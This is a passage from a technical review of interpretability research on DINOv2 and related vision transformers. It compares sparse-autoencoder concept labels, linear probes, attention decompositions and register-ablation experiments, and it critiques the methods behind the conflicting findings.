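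To check whether Gemma 3 had biased the labels, they projected the activations into CLIP's representation space and found a similar organisation. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one captioning model, but they give no figure for the agreement. It is also unclear how they made the codes sparse, because the method section describes a penalty on the size of the codes, whereas the training summary describes TopK with six active codes per token.

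| | Fel and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DINOv2-B with registers | DINOv2-S, with registers for the register features and without them for the outliers |
| Layer | Output | 8 of 12 |
| Dictionary | One for all tokens, 32,000 atoms | One per token group, 2,048 atoms each |
| Register features studied | Only those that never fire on other tokens | All |
| Source of labels | The researchers' own inspection | Gemma 3's descriptions of patches |
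| Register content | Lighting, blur, lens effects, style | High-level semantic categories |
| Outlier content | Not studied | Background and texture |

### Do outlier tokens represent texture?

The texture labels may reflect where outlier tokens occur. These tokens are mostly on plain background, so a caption of the patches underneath will usually mention background or texture, whatever the tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers hold more global and less local information than other patches, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes them the same way. If this is right, a patch crop is an especially poor guide to what an outlier token represents.

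It is also uncertain whether Varma and colleagues studied true outliers. They selected the longest 2.37% of patch tokens, the outlier rate that Darcet and colleagues reported for a much larger model. With 256 patches, this rule picks about six per image even if none of them is unusually long. A histogram of token lengths in DINOv2-S would show whether the selected tokens form a separate group.

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used SAEs to study outliers without labelling the patches underneath. It took two crops of the same image, one shifted diagonally by one patch. Where the crops overlap, the patches have identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings. A concept that depends on a patch's content should move with that patch, while one that depends on the wider context may appear on a different patch.

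Their Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far a concept jumps. For the five images that activate a concept most strongly, Ro and colleagues turn its activations in each crop into proportions over the overlapping patches. They then calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance the activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. Dividing by the diagonal of the overlapping area makes models with different grids comparable:

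CDS = average of EMD / (√2 (p − s))

Here p is the number of patches along one side of the image and s is the shift in patches. For a 16 × 16 grid and a shift of one, the diagonal is 21.2 patch widths. If all of a concept's activation moved three patches across and four down, the EMD would be 5 and the score for that image would be 0.24. In CLIP, most concepts scored low, but a smaller group scored clearly higher.

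In the base-sized CLIP model, the high-scoring concepts had an average activation of 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other patches, while the low-scoring concepts averaged 10.4 on outliers and 31.5 elsewhere. In another CLIP model, the top images for high-scoring concepts seemed to have less in common than those for low-scoring ones, although some were broadly related. So it is safer to call the high-scoring concepts "context-dependent" than to assign them a particular meaning.

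The supplement to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the tests on DINOv2, on the supervised model DeiT3, and on SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. The table gives the results for the base-sized models. The first two columns of numbers show how far the class token's attention to each kind of patch moved, in patch widths. The last three show the ADE20K segmentation score with all concepts, without the high-scoring concepts, and without the low-scoring ones.

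| Model | Shift, other patches | Shift, outliers | ADE20K, all concepts | Without context-dependent concepts | Without local concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 6.96 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| DeiT3 | 0.38 | 5.97 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 3.75 | 7.18 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

Attention to outliers changed much more in all three models. Part of the gap may be due to the small number of outliers, since a change in one strongly affects the average. Even so, the compared patches had identical pixels, so a patch's texture alone can't determine whether its token becomes an outlier. The segmentation scores are also evidence against the idea of a texture sink. If the context-dependent concepts held much of the model's information about local texture, removing them should have hurt segmentation, but the scores barely changed.

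These results don't show what information DINOv2's outliers hold instead. The SAE reconstructed them with an average of about seven active atoms, compared with 29 for all patch tokens, and left only 0.1% of their variance unexplained. One dominant direction could account for most of that success. If an outlier's norm were ten times an ordinary patch's, 0.1% of its squared norm would equal 10% of the ordinary patch's squared norm. The SAE could therefore fail to capture image content in the outliers despite its low reconstruction error.

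### Why the accounts of registers differ

The difference in layers is unlikely to explain why Fel and colleagues found photographic properties on registers while Varma and colleagues found semantic categories. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for 6,600 SAE concepts from all layers of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Early layers mostly had concepts for simple attributes such as colours and lines, while later layers had more for objects and their parts. This trend suggests that Fel and colleagues should have found more semantic concepts than Varma and colleagues, because they used a later layer. Registers could still be an exception, because the trend is not specific to them.

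The difference in model size also seems to predict the opposite result. When Ro and colleagues removed the local concepts from DINOv2's patches, ImageNet accuracy fell less in larger models, so the remaining context-dependent concepts were more useful for recognising objects in those models. If registers followed the same pattern, DINOv2-B should have more semantic register concepts than DINOv2-S. This is only weak evidence, because the smallest DINOv2 model in that comparison was the base size and the experiment did not include registers. Applying Varma and colleagues' labelling method to their released SAEs for DINOv2-B at layer 11 would directly test the effects of layer and size.

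The choice of features is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. Suppose a register activates a "dog" concept, which also fires on patches, and a motion-blur concept, which fires only on registers. Fel and colleagues would describe only the motion-blur concept, since the "dog" concept is not exclusive to registers. An SAE trained on registers alone could learn both, and Varma and colleagues would include both in their results. Both accounts could then be correct about different sets of concepts. Labeling the concepts in Fel and colleagues' dictionary that fire on both registers and patches would test this. If many of them were object categories, most of the disagreement would disappear.

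The labelling method could matter just as much. Varma and colleagues do not explain how they found the nine strongest patches for features learned from registers, which have no patches of their own. If they ran the register SAE on patch tokens, the crops show patches whose vectors resemble a register feature, which may not be what activates that feature on a register. Small crops also rule out some labels, because lens distortion isn't visible in a single patch and a patch from a dim room can look the same as one from a dark object. Labelling the same register features from both crops and whole images would show how much the method affects the labels. If the crops gave object categories and the whole images gave photographic properties, the crops would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

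### What a blind test would need

Neither group measured how accurate its labels for register concepts were, or compared them with labels from people who did not know the token type. The residual replacement study is a useful model for such a test. Its raters judged a random mixture of SAE features and single neurons, 640 per layer, without knowing which was which. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable, and 16 people from outside the field repeated the task. Both sets of raters found the SAE features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The raters saw the most strongly activated patch as well as whole images, but a comparison of token types would have to leave the patch out because it would reveal which concepts were from registers.

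A fair sample would draw concepts at random from four groups: register-only concepts, concepts that registers share with patches, patch-only concepts, and fake concepts made from random sets of images. Concepts in the three real groups should fire in similar numbers of images, since rarity may affect how easy a concept is to label. The fake concepts would show how often people find a common theme where none exists.

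The test could then have two stages. In the first, raters would see the images that most strongly activate a concept, write a label, and choose whether it describes an object, a scene, a photographic property or none of these. In the second, different raters would see only the label and a new set of images, and try to pick out the half that activates the concept. A vague or mistaken label wouldn't help them choose, so their accuracy would be close to 50%.

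The new images should also separate possible explanations by varying features that usually occur together. For a concept labelled "caustics", they should include underwater scenes without ripples of light and swimming pools with ripples but no fish. The changes in the earlier table would provide a further check that doesn't depend on human judgement.

If each group had 100 concepts, the difference between two groups' shares of photographic labels would have a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points. That would be enough to show a clear difference if 70% of register-only concepts and 20% of patch-only concepts received such labels. Distinguishing 30% from 20% would take about 300 concepts per group, which may be close to the total number of register-only concepts.

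Captioning models could describe many of these concepts if their answers agreed with people's on a smaller sample. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, similarly used a large user study to build a benchmark for their automatic measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. For registers, the sample that people describe should include plenty of blurred, distorted and unusually lit photographs, because a model that names objects well may still miss these properties.

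## Measuring what image-level information each token carries

Concept labels depend on the labeller's judgement, and the concepts depend on the dictionary. Two measurements avoid both problems. A linear probe tests what information a simple classifier can extract from one token. Decomposing the class token's attention update shows which tokens contributed to it.

### Probing one token at a time

A linear probe takes a token's vector x and computes a probability for each category c:

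p(c | x) = exp(w_c · x + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · x + b_k)

Researchers leave the vision transformer unchanged, train only the weights w_c and b_c on labelled images, and measure accuracy on new images. If a probe can identify the type of aircraft from a single register, that register must contain the information in a form that weighted sums can pick out.

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what outlier tokens contain. They ran images through DINOv2-g, picked one ordinary patch or one outlier at random from each image, and trained a classifier on that token alone. The table gives percent accuracy on seven of their 14 datasets.

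| Dataset | Class token | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Bird species | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Textures | 85.2 | 63.1 | 84.9 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.9 | 73.2 | 97.6 |

Outliers beat ordinary patches on all 14 datasets, with the widest margins on datasets whose categories differ only in detail. Darcet and colleagues then compared DINOv2 models with and without a register on the aircraft data. Without a register, outliers reached 73.3%. With one register, the outliers disappeared. The register reached 71.1%, the class token 85.2% and an ordinary patch 14.5%. This is good evidence that the register took over the outliers' role.

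The size of such gaps depends on how the probe is trained. When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on the same giant model, ordinary patches scored 50.0% and outliers 68.3%, a gap of 18 points instead of three. They trained on only 200,000 images, about a sixth of ImageNet, which may be too few for a probe to detect a weak signal in an ordinary patch. In the small DINOv2 model, which has no real outliers, the 2% of patches with the largest norms scored 57.0% and the rest 55.6%.

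A low score for a single patch is also weak evidence about the patches as a group. If a "rabbit" concept covers 20 of 256 patches, a randomly chosen patch misses it 92% of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier for DINOv2-B on the average patch and the four registers, without the class token, and it reached 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.1% for the class token and the average patch together.

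Probe accuracy and concept footprints therefore measure different things. The class token has the best accuracy on most datasets, although Fel and colleagues found only one concept exclusive to it in DINOv2-B. The register result is harder to reconcile with their finding that register-only concepts do not represent objects. Like the semantic categories that Varma and colleagues found, the information about aircraft could be in concepts that registers share with other tokens. It could also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The models also differ, so the four registers in DINOv2-B may hold less of this information than the single register that Darcet and colleagues tested.

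An SAE makes it possible to check this by training one probe on only the codes of a register's exclusive concepts, another on only the codes of its shared concepts, and a third on only the reconstruction error. If the shared codes identified aircraft and the exclusive codes did not, both findings would hold.

### Probing for colour

Most probes predict categories, so they are a poor test of whether tokens carry information about lighting, blur and style. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) instead predicted simple properties of the image from the tokens of DINOv2-B with registers, the model that Fel and colleagues studied. They measured success with R², the share of the variation between images that a probe's predictions account for.

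A linear probe predicted an image's mean colour from the average patch alone with an R² of 0.735. Adding the four registers raised this to 0.820, removing about a third of the remaining error. For predicting an 8 × 8 thumbnail, adding the registers raised R² only from 0.211 to 0.228.

A second experiment gave the probe all 256 patches instead of their average. Adding the registers raised R² for mean colour from 0.573 to 0.663. Adding registers from other images or random noise instead brought no improvement over the patches alone, so the gain came from information about the image itself.

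All the patches together predicted colour less well than their average did. The full set can't contain less information, because any weighted sum of the average is also a weighted sum of the individual patches. But the probe had to find the right weights for 196,608 numbers from 5,000 images. The two experiments also used different fitting procedures, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Drexlin and colleagues therefore conclude that registers make colour easier to read, not that patches lack it.

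A property such as warm lighting may therefore also be readable from the patch tokens, even though its concept is active only on register tokens. In the patches, the property could be spread over many weakly active concepts.

Drexlin and colleagues also trained networks to rebuild photographs from DINOv2's tokens. A network that received only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and their layout. A token can encode an aircraft's type without encoding its outline or position, so this result is consistent with that of the aircraft probe.

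When the network received all the patches, adding the class token reduced its error score from 4.84 to 4.75. Adding the registers instead reduced it to 4.61, and adding both reduced it to 4.59. Registers therefore seem to hold more information about a picture's appearance than the class token does, although this compares four registers with one class token.

### Registers as extra features for a classifier

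Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average patch, and DINOv2-B's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs went from 85.1% to 84.9%. Accuracy should have risen if the registers held information that the class token lacked.

In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained two linear classifiers on ImageNet. One used the class token and the average patch token, and the other used the class token and the average register token. They tested both on images unlike those seen in training, from ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with the average patch, then with the average register.

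| DINOv2 model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84.2 → 83.8 | 54.6 → 57.9 | 65.0 → 68.8 | 53.6 → 55.1 |
| Large | 86.7 → 85.8 | 73.7 → 75.3 | 76.3 → 79.2 | 61.9 → 62.8 |
| Giant | 87.1 → 86.6 | 75.4 → 78.1 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 62.9 → 64.4 |

The register version was better in all nine tests on unfamiliar images and slightly worse on ImageNet. It was also better at flagging images that belong to none of the categories. With the base model set to accept 95% of normal images, the register version wrongly accepted 23.0% of these images on average, compared with 28.6% for the other version.

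One explanation is that the registers describe style or lighting, and the classifier uses this information to correct for the effect of style or lighting on the class token. But the experiment replaces the average patch with the registers, so the improvement could come from dropping the average patch. That average includes a lot of background, which is misleading when an object appears in an unusual setting. Yellapragada and colleagues' results table has no row for the class token alone, which would separate the two explanations. They also found that a classifier trained on registers without the class token generalised worse, so registers don't replace it.

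### Tracing the class token's content

A probe can't reveal how information reached a token. For the class token, the arithmetic of attention makes this possible, because the update is a sum with one term for every head h and every source token i:

update = Σ_h Σ_i α_i^h W^h x_i

Here x_i is the source token after normalisation, α_i^h is the attention weight, and W^h combines the head's value map with its share of the output map. Grouping the terms by source splits the update into a sum of three parts, from the patches, the registers and the class token itself. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the individual patch terms in CLIP, mapping each into CLIP's shared image-text space so that it can be compared with words.

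Attention weights alone don't measure how much each group of tokens contributes to the class token's update, because they don't account for the value vectors they multiply. Suppose the class token gives 80% of its attention to patches, whose average value vector is (1, 0), and 20% to registers, whose average is (0, 6). The patches contribute (0.8, 0) and the registers contribute (0, 1.2), so the registers contribute more despite receiving a quarter as much attention. The full update is their sum, (0.8, 1.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the patch contribution and 0.83 with the register contribution.

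A patch token's contribution also differs from the contribution of its square of the image, because by the last layer the token has taken in information from across the image. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), which automates such breakdowns for many kinds of vision transformer, points out that the tokens in the sum are a layer's inputs, not parts of the picture.

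### Does the class token summarise the patches?

Many researchers take a map of the class token's attention to show what the model used. This assumes that the global representation is a weighted average of local patch features. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. They tested it on the four DINOv2 models with registers, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

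In the last attention layer, they set the class token's attention to all registers to zero, which leaves an output made from patches. They did the reverse to get an output made from registers. They then compared each with the normal attention output, using photographs from the COCO dataset and a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two versions of the output, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted:

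CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

The matrix XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of images are similar in both outputs, and it reaches 1 when the two patterns of similarity are identical up to scale. If each output were a single number per image, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two outputs.

For the small and base models, the patch output matched the normal output almost perfectly. This did not hold for the two larger models, and in the giant one the register output was closer to the normal output than the patch output was. The two larger models also give registers a larger share of the class token's attention.

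Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and tested it on the patch output. It performed poorly for the large and giant models. In one example from the giant model, the cosine similarity between the patch output and the normal output was −0.0092, so the two were almost perpendicular.

The CKA result is the most convincing of the three. Suppose the registers added the same long vector to the class token for every image. The patch output could then be nearly perpendicular to the normal output, and a classifier trained on the normal output could fail without that vector, even if everything specific to the image came from the patches. CKA subtracts the mean, so a constant vector doesn't affect it. Training a new classifier on the patch output would show whether the patches lack category information.

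A few extreme coordinates make registers look almost constant across images. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm at the input to the last layer had an average cosine of 0.9989 between images. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, but they are perpendicular without the first coordinate. Lappe and Giese found that the normalisation before attention scales the extreme coordinates down, so the class token can still receive the information that differs between images. An SAE trained on the vectors before normalisation would therefore have very different inputs from those the attention layer uses.

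The breakdown supports the idea that DINOv2-B's class token shares concepts with patches because attention builds the class token's content from patch content. DINOv2-B has 86 million parameters and is one of the models whose last attention layer builds the class token's update almost entirely from patches. If this explanation is right, an SAE trained on the giant model should find more concepts that fire on both the class token and the registers.

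### The class token as a register

Lappe and Giese also examined DINOv2 models without registers. Because attention only adds to the class token's running total, the token can carry information forward without reading any patch in the last layer:

new class token = patch part + part from the class token's own value + previous class token

The patch part and the previous vector were both substantial in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the previous vector was far longer than the patch part. The class token also changed abruptly at the last layer in the smaller models, but approached its final value gradually in the giant model. CKA again showed a poor match between the patch part and the full output in the larger models. This is why Lappe and Giese describe the class token itself as a register, an extra token in which the model can store global information long before the last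 layer.

The giant model still uses the patches, since all the image information in the class token came from patches at some layer. A breakdown of the last layer misses information that arrived earlier. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses sparse dictionaries to connect the MLPs of different layers. It attributes the final class token to many layers, including several early ones, but patch tokens mostly to their own layer. The sources of a class-token concept may therefore lie well before the layer where an SAE detects it.

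Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. A design called CaiT comes close, since its class token joins only for two final layers, after the patches have passed through all the blocks. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained this design with the DINOv2 method at the large size. It scored 84.0% on ImageNet accuracy and 43.5 on ADE20K segmentation, compared with 85.3% and 45.7 for the standard design. With a separate fix for outliers, the differences shrank to 0.2 and 0.9 points. A late class token may therefore make attention maps easier to trust with only a modest loss of accuracy.

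### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

Marouani and colleagues keep the class token throughout and give it some weights of its own. The normalisation layers in standard models already separate class and patch tokens before attention, which suggests that some of the shared weights' capacity goes to telling the two types apart. The table shows their results for large DINOv2 models trained with separate weights. Segmentation and depth results are averages over three benchmarks each, and a lower depth error is better.

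| Separate weights | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation in all blocks | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| The same, plus attention inputs in the first third of blocks | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| The same, plus attention outputs and MLPs in those blocks | 33% | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.174 |

The extra parameters can't be the main reason for the gain, because the largest model was not the best and normalisation alone produced half of the improvement in segmentation. The ADE20K score of a large model with four registers also rose, from 45.6 to 47.5, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 85.3%. At the base size, the ADE20K score rose only from 38.3 to 38.5.

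These experiments suggest a test for the one class-only concept in DINOv2-B. If shared layers use this concept to identify the class token, it might be weaker or absent in a model with separate weights for the class token, where it would be less necessary.

Information also flows from the class token back to the patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer with only attention and residual connections, in which the class token keeps a fixed direction. Each time the patches attend to the class token, they become more like it. If every patch put 20% of its attention on the class token, the largest difference between a patch and the class token, relative to the class token's length, would shrink by at least 10% per layer, or about 72% over twelve layers. Real models have MLPs and other components that can keep tokens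 distinct, but this is a second reason to expect class and patch tokens to share concepts.

### Readable information may go unused

A probe learns its own weights, so it may use directions that the model doesn't. Suppose the first coordinate of a register is +2 for dogs and −2 for cats, but every attention head that takes input from the register uses only the second coordinate. A probe would separate dogs from cats perfectly, yet the register would have no influence on how the model distinguishes them. Even if the model did use the first coordinate, removing the register would change little if the model also got the same information from the patches.

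This seems to happen in practice. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) could read an image's category from individual registers in small DINO models, but replacing the registers with those from other images hardly affected the models' accuracy.

As with an SAE, it is better to probe a register token just before the last attention layer, because the model can't use what the last block adds to the register.

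The breakdown of the attention update is closer to the model's actual computation, because it uses the model's own weights, and it can be extended to single concepts. Before the SAE's selection step, a concept's score is a weighted sum of the token's coordinates. If u_s is the part of the class token that came from source s, and e_j holds the encoder's weights for concept j, then

score_j = Σ_s e_j · u_s + constant

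This would show, for instance, whether a "rabbit" concept on the class token got most of its score from patches, registers or earlier layers. The sum is exact for the vector just after attention. Extending it to DINOv2's output requires a separate term for the last MLP's update and a final normalisation fixed at its value for that image. Even then, the terms show where a score came from, but not what would happen if that source were removed, since other parts of the model might compensate.

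## Testing whether the model depends on its registers

Ablation tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can extract. Researchers replace some of the network's activations while it processes an image, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the results get. The outcome can depend on what they use as the replacement. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, setting the registers to zero makes the results much worse, while swapping in another image's registers changes almost nothing.

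### Why zeros mislead

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the model's performance. The replacement can delete information about the input that later layers need, or it can "spoof" those layers by giving them false information or a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model depends on the information the component contained.

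Setting a register to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they have received before, so it is not a neutral replacement. Registers start from learned, nonzero vectors, and the later layers were trained on the vectors that develop from them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls activations from other inputs probably the most principled replacement because they occur naturally.

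Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation is spoofing in GPT-2, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For each attention head and MLP, they searched for the constant vector that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. Any constant deletes everything specific to the input, so the extra damage from a worse constant must be spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros and 33% as much as the component's mean. About nine-tenths of the damage from zeros was therefore spoofing.

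Attention is a likely route for spoofing in registers. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head with nothing to add to a token must still put its weight somewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from many others. Some of these sinks have value vectors close to zero, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing.

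Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to such a register and 20% to patches whose average value is v, so the update is 0.2v. Setting the register's whole vector to zero also changes the score that determines its weight. If that weight fell to zero, the patches would receive all of the head's weight and the update would be v, five times as large. The output would change a lot even though the register had contributed no information.

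Fesser and colleagues showed this in a one-layer transformer that had to leave some tokens unchanged. After training, those tokens put 99% of their attention on a sink whose value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.14, and giving the sink an ordinary token's value vector raised it to 0.50.

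Pretrained vision transformers also have sinks that add much the same non-zero vector to many tokens. Zeroing the values of these sinks changed the patches substantially. Replacing the values with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, changed the patches much less than replacing them with an ordinary value did. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the registers act as both kinds of sink, mostly the near-zero kind. Much of a register's effect on other tokens may therefore be the same for every image, and replacing the register with an average one would preserve that part of the effect.

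*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with a mean, or with an activation from another input, removes what varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. For registers, this tests whether the model needs their image-specific content.

### Replacing every register after every block

Parodi and colleagues compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They tested the small and base sizes of each. In the models with registers, they overwrote all four after every block, so the registers could no longer pass on information about the image being processed. They used four replacements:

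- zeros
- the mean register for that layer, calculated from 5,000 ImageNet images
- random noise with the same mean and variance in each coordinate
- registers from other images in the same batch, reshuffled at every layer

The table shows the results for the small models. Classification uses the class token. Correspondence means matching patches between two altered versions of a photograph, and segmentation means labelling each patch. Patch similarity is the cosine between a patch's final vector with the original registers and its final vector with the replacements.

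| Measure and model | Original registers | Zeros | Mean | Noise | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (%), DINOv2 | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Classification (%), DINOv3 | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Correspondence (%), DINOv2 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Correspondence (%), DINOv3 | 78.9 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Segmentation score, DINOv2 | 71.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
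| Segmentation score, DINOv3 | 78.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Patch similarity, DINOv2 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Patch similarity, DINOv3 | 1 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Only replacing the registers with zeros noticeably hurt performance. The same was true of the base models, where zeros cut classification accuracy from 74.5% to 55.2% in DINOv2-B, the model that Fel and colleagues studied, and from 73.3% to 36.8% in DINOv3. All three controls kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the original. Calculating the mean from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed accuracy in the small models by at most 0.1 points, so the mean doesn't need to be precise.

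The patch similarities show how much the controls altered the model's internal state. In DINOv2, the cosine of 0.959 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the patches did change, but in ways that hardly affected the tasks. In DINOv3, the angle was under four degrees, so the image-specific part of the registers has little effect on the patches in that model.

The controls also show that the register-only concepts have limited importance for these tasks. With another image's registers, a sharp daylight photograph may receive concepts for blur or dim light, yet the scores hold up. The swap also replaces the registers' information about object categories. An earlier account of the work, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, reports that three of the four registers in small DINOv2 each predicted an image's category with 61–64% accuracy, close to the class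 token's 67.3%. The model can evidently do without this information, though other tokens may be compensating for its loss.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had already reported a similar experiment in 2024, in which every register at every layer was fixed to its mean over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small DINOv2 model, from 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model, and from 86.3% to 86.2% in the large model, and stayed at 87.0% in the giant model. The paper concludes that registers act as learned biases, which are constants that attention adds regardless of the image.

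Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's class token draws heavily on registers in the last attention layer. This is consistent with the giant model's result if the same information can also reach the classifier through the patches.

### Attention, patch geometry and the class token

Registers still affect how the model works. In the last layer of the small models, registers receive 17.9% of the class token's attention in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. They would receive about 2% if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. In DINOv2-B they receive 25.6%, and one register alone receives 23.5%.

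As a control, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patches instead of the four registers. Classification scores fell by at most one point in the small models and 2.3 points in the base models. But in small DINOv2, an average patch receives at most 0.3% of the class token's attention, so zeroing four patches disturbs about 1.3% of that attention, while zeroing the four registers disturbs 17.9%. A fairer control would zero enough patches to match the registers' share.

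The patch vectors also differ between models with and without registers. Parodi and colleagues measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the patches of one image use. Effective rank is calculated in the same way as the effective number of tokens, but from the variance along each direction. In the last layer of the small models, the median fell from 13.5 in DINOv2 without registers to 8.7 with them, and to 4.0 in DINOv3. In the base models, the corresponding medians were 20.1, 13.9 and 6.6.

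This narrowing does not happen at every depth. After layer 6, small DINOv2 had a higher effective rank with registers (41.7) than without (32.3). The models come from separate training runs, and DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in several other ways, so the comparison can't show that registers cause the narrowing.

Replacing the class token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. This was inevitable because the classifier reads the class token after the last block, where the intervention had given every image the same vector. None of the tasks reads the registers directly, so replacing them could not cause the same failure. Parodi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the class token's content is specific to the image and that only registers tolerate replacement. Measuring segmentation with an averaged class token would be a fairer comparison,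 since segmentation reads only patches.

They report that setting the class token to zero lowered the segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 in small DINOv2 without registers, but by only 0.7 points with registers. They infer that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. Zeroing is usually too harsh a test, so the small effect with registers is convincing, but the large effect without them is less so. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main attention sink in the early layers of larger DINOv2 models without registers, so much of the damage could be the same kind of spoofing that the replacement controls revealed for registers.

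### Removing features instead of whole tokens

Varma and colleagues removed individual SAE features at layer 8 of small DINOv2. They encoded a token, set its five most active features to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. They then measured how far the representation's cosine similarity to the original fell, and repeated the test with the five least active features.

| SAE | Drop, top five features | Drop, bottom five features |
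|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outlier tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues calculate from the top-five results that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for keeping the representation stable. But if the meaning of the removed features caused the drop, removing the strongest features should cause a much larger drop than removing the weakest. For registers, the two drops differ by 1.12 points, so almost 98% of the drop occurs whichever set they remove.

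Overlap between the top five and bottom five features may explain part of this. According to the paper's training summary, each token has exactly six active features, so any top five and bottom five chosen from those six share at least four. If Varma and colleagues selected features separately for each register, and only from the active ones, the two ablations removed nearly the same features.

The SAE's own errors may matter more. Even before any features were removed, the cosine between a register and its reconstruction was only about 0.63, so replacing the register with its full reconstruction would turn its vector by about 51 degrees. Running the model with this full reconstruction would show how much of the 48% drop comes from removing features. The outlier SAE was about equally inaccurate, yet ablating its features had almost no effect. This is some evidence that the model is more sensitive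 to damaged registers than to damaged outliers, but not that it needs the registers' particular features.

To explain the near-equal drops, Varma and colleagues replaced the registers with mean values, one after another. Replacing one reduced similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second abruptly lowered it to about 0.50. They infer that the registers work as a shared buffer that can lose one member. They think the damage depends mainly on whether an intervention exceeds this capacity, not on what the removed features mean.

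Past that point, the same five SAE features were the most active regardless of the image. Varma and colleagues call this pattern the "Global Register Signature" and interpret it as a general stabilising function that keeps noise away from the other tokens. This interpretation fits poorly with their main claim that register features matter because they are semantic.

The signature could also have a simpler cause. A mean-ablated register has the same vector for every image, and an SAE gives the same features for the same vector. If Varma and colleagues read the signature from the replaced registers, it had to be the same for every image. The signature would be more informative if it appeared on registers they had not ablated, and if the same five features were not already the strongest there before the ablation.

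### Two conflicting results for the same model

Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers with mean values and found a patch similarity of 0.96. Varma and colleagues replaced two and reported a drop of about 0.50. Both groups used the same published weights for small DINOv2 with registers, so the difference must come from the method.

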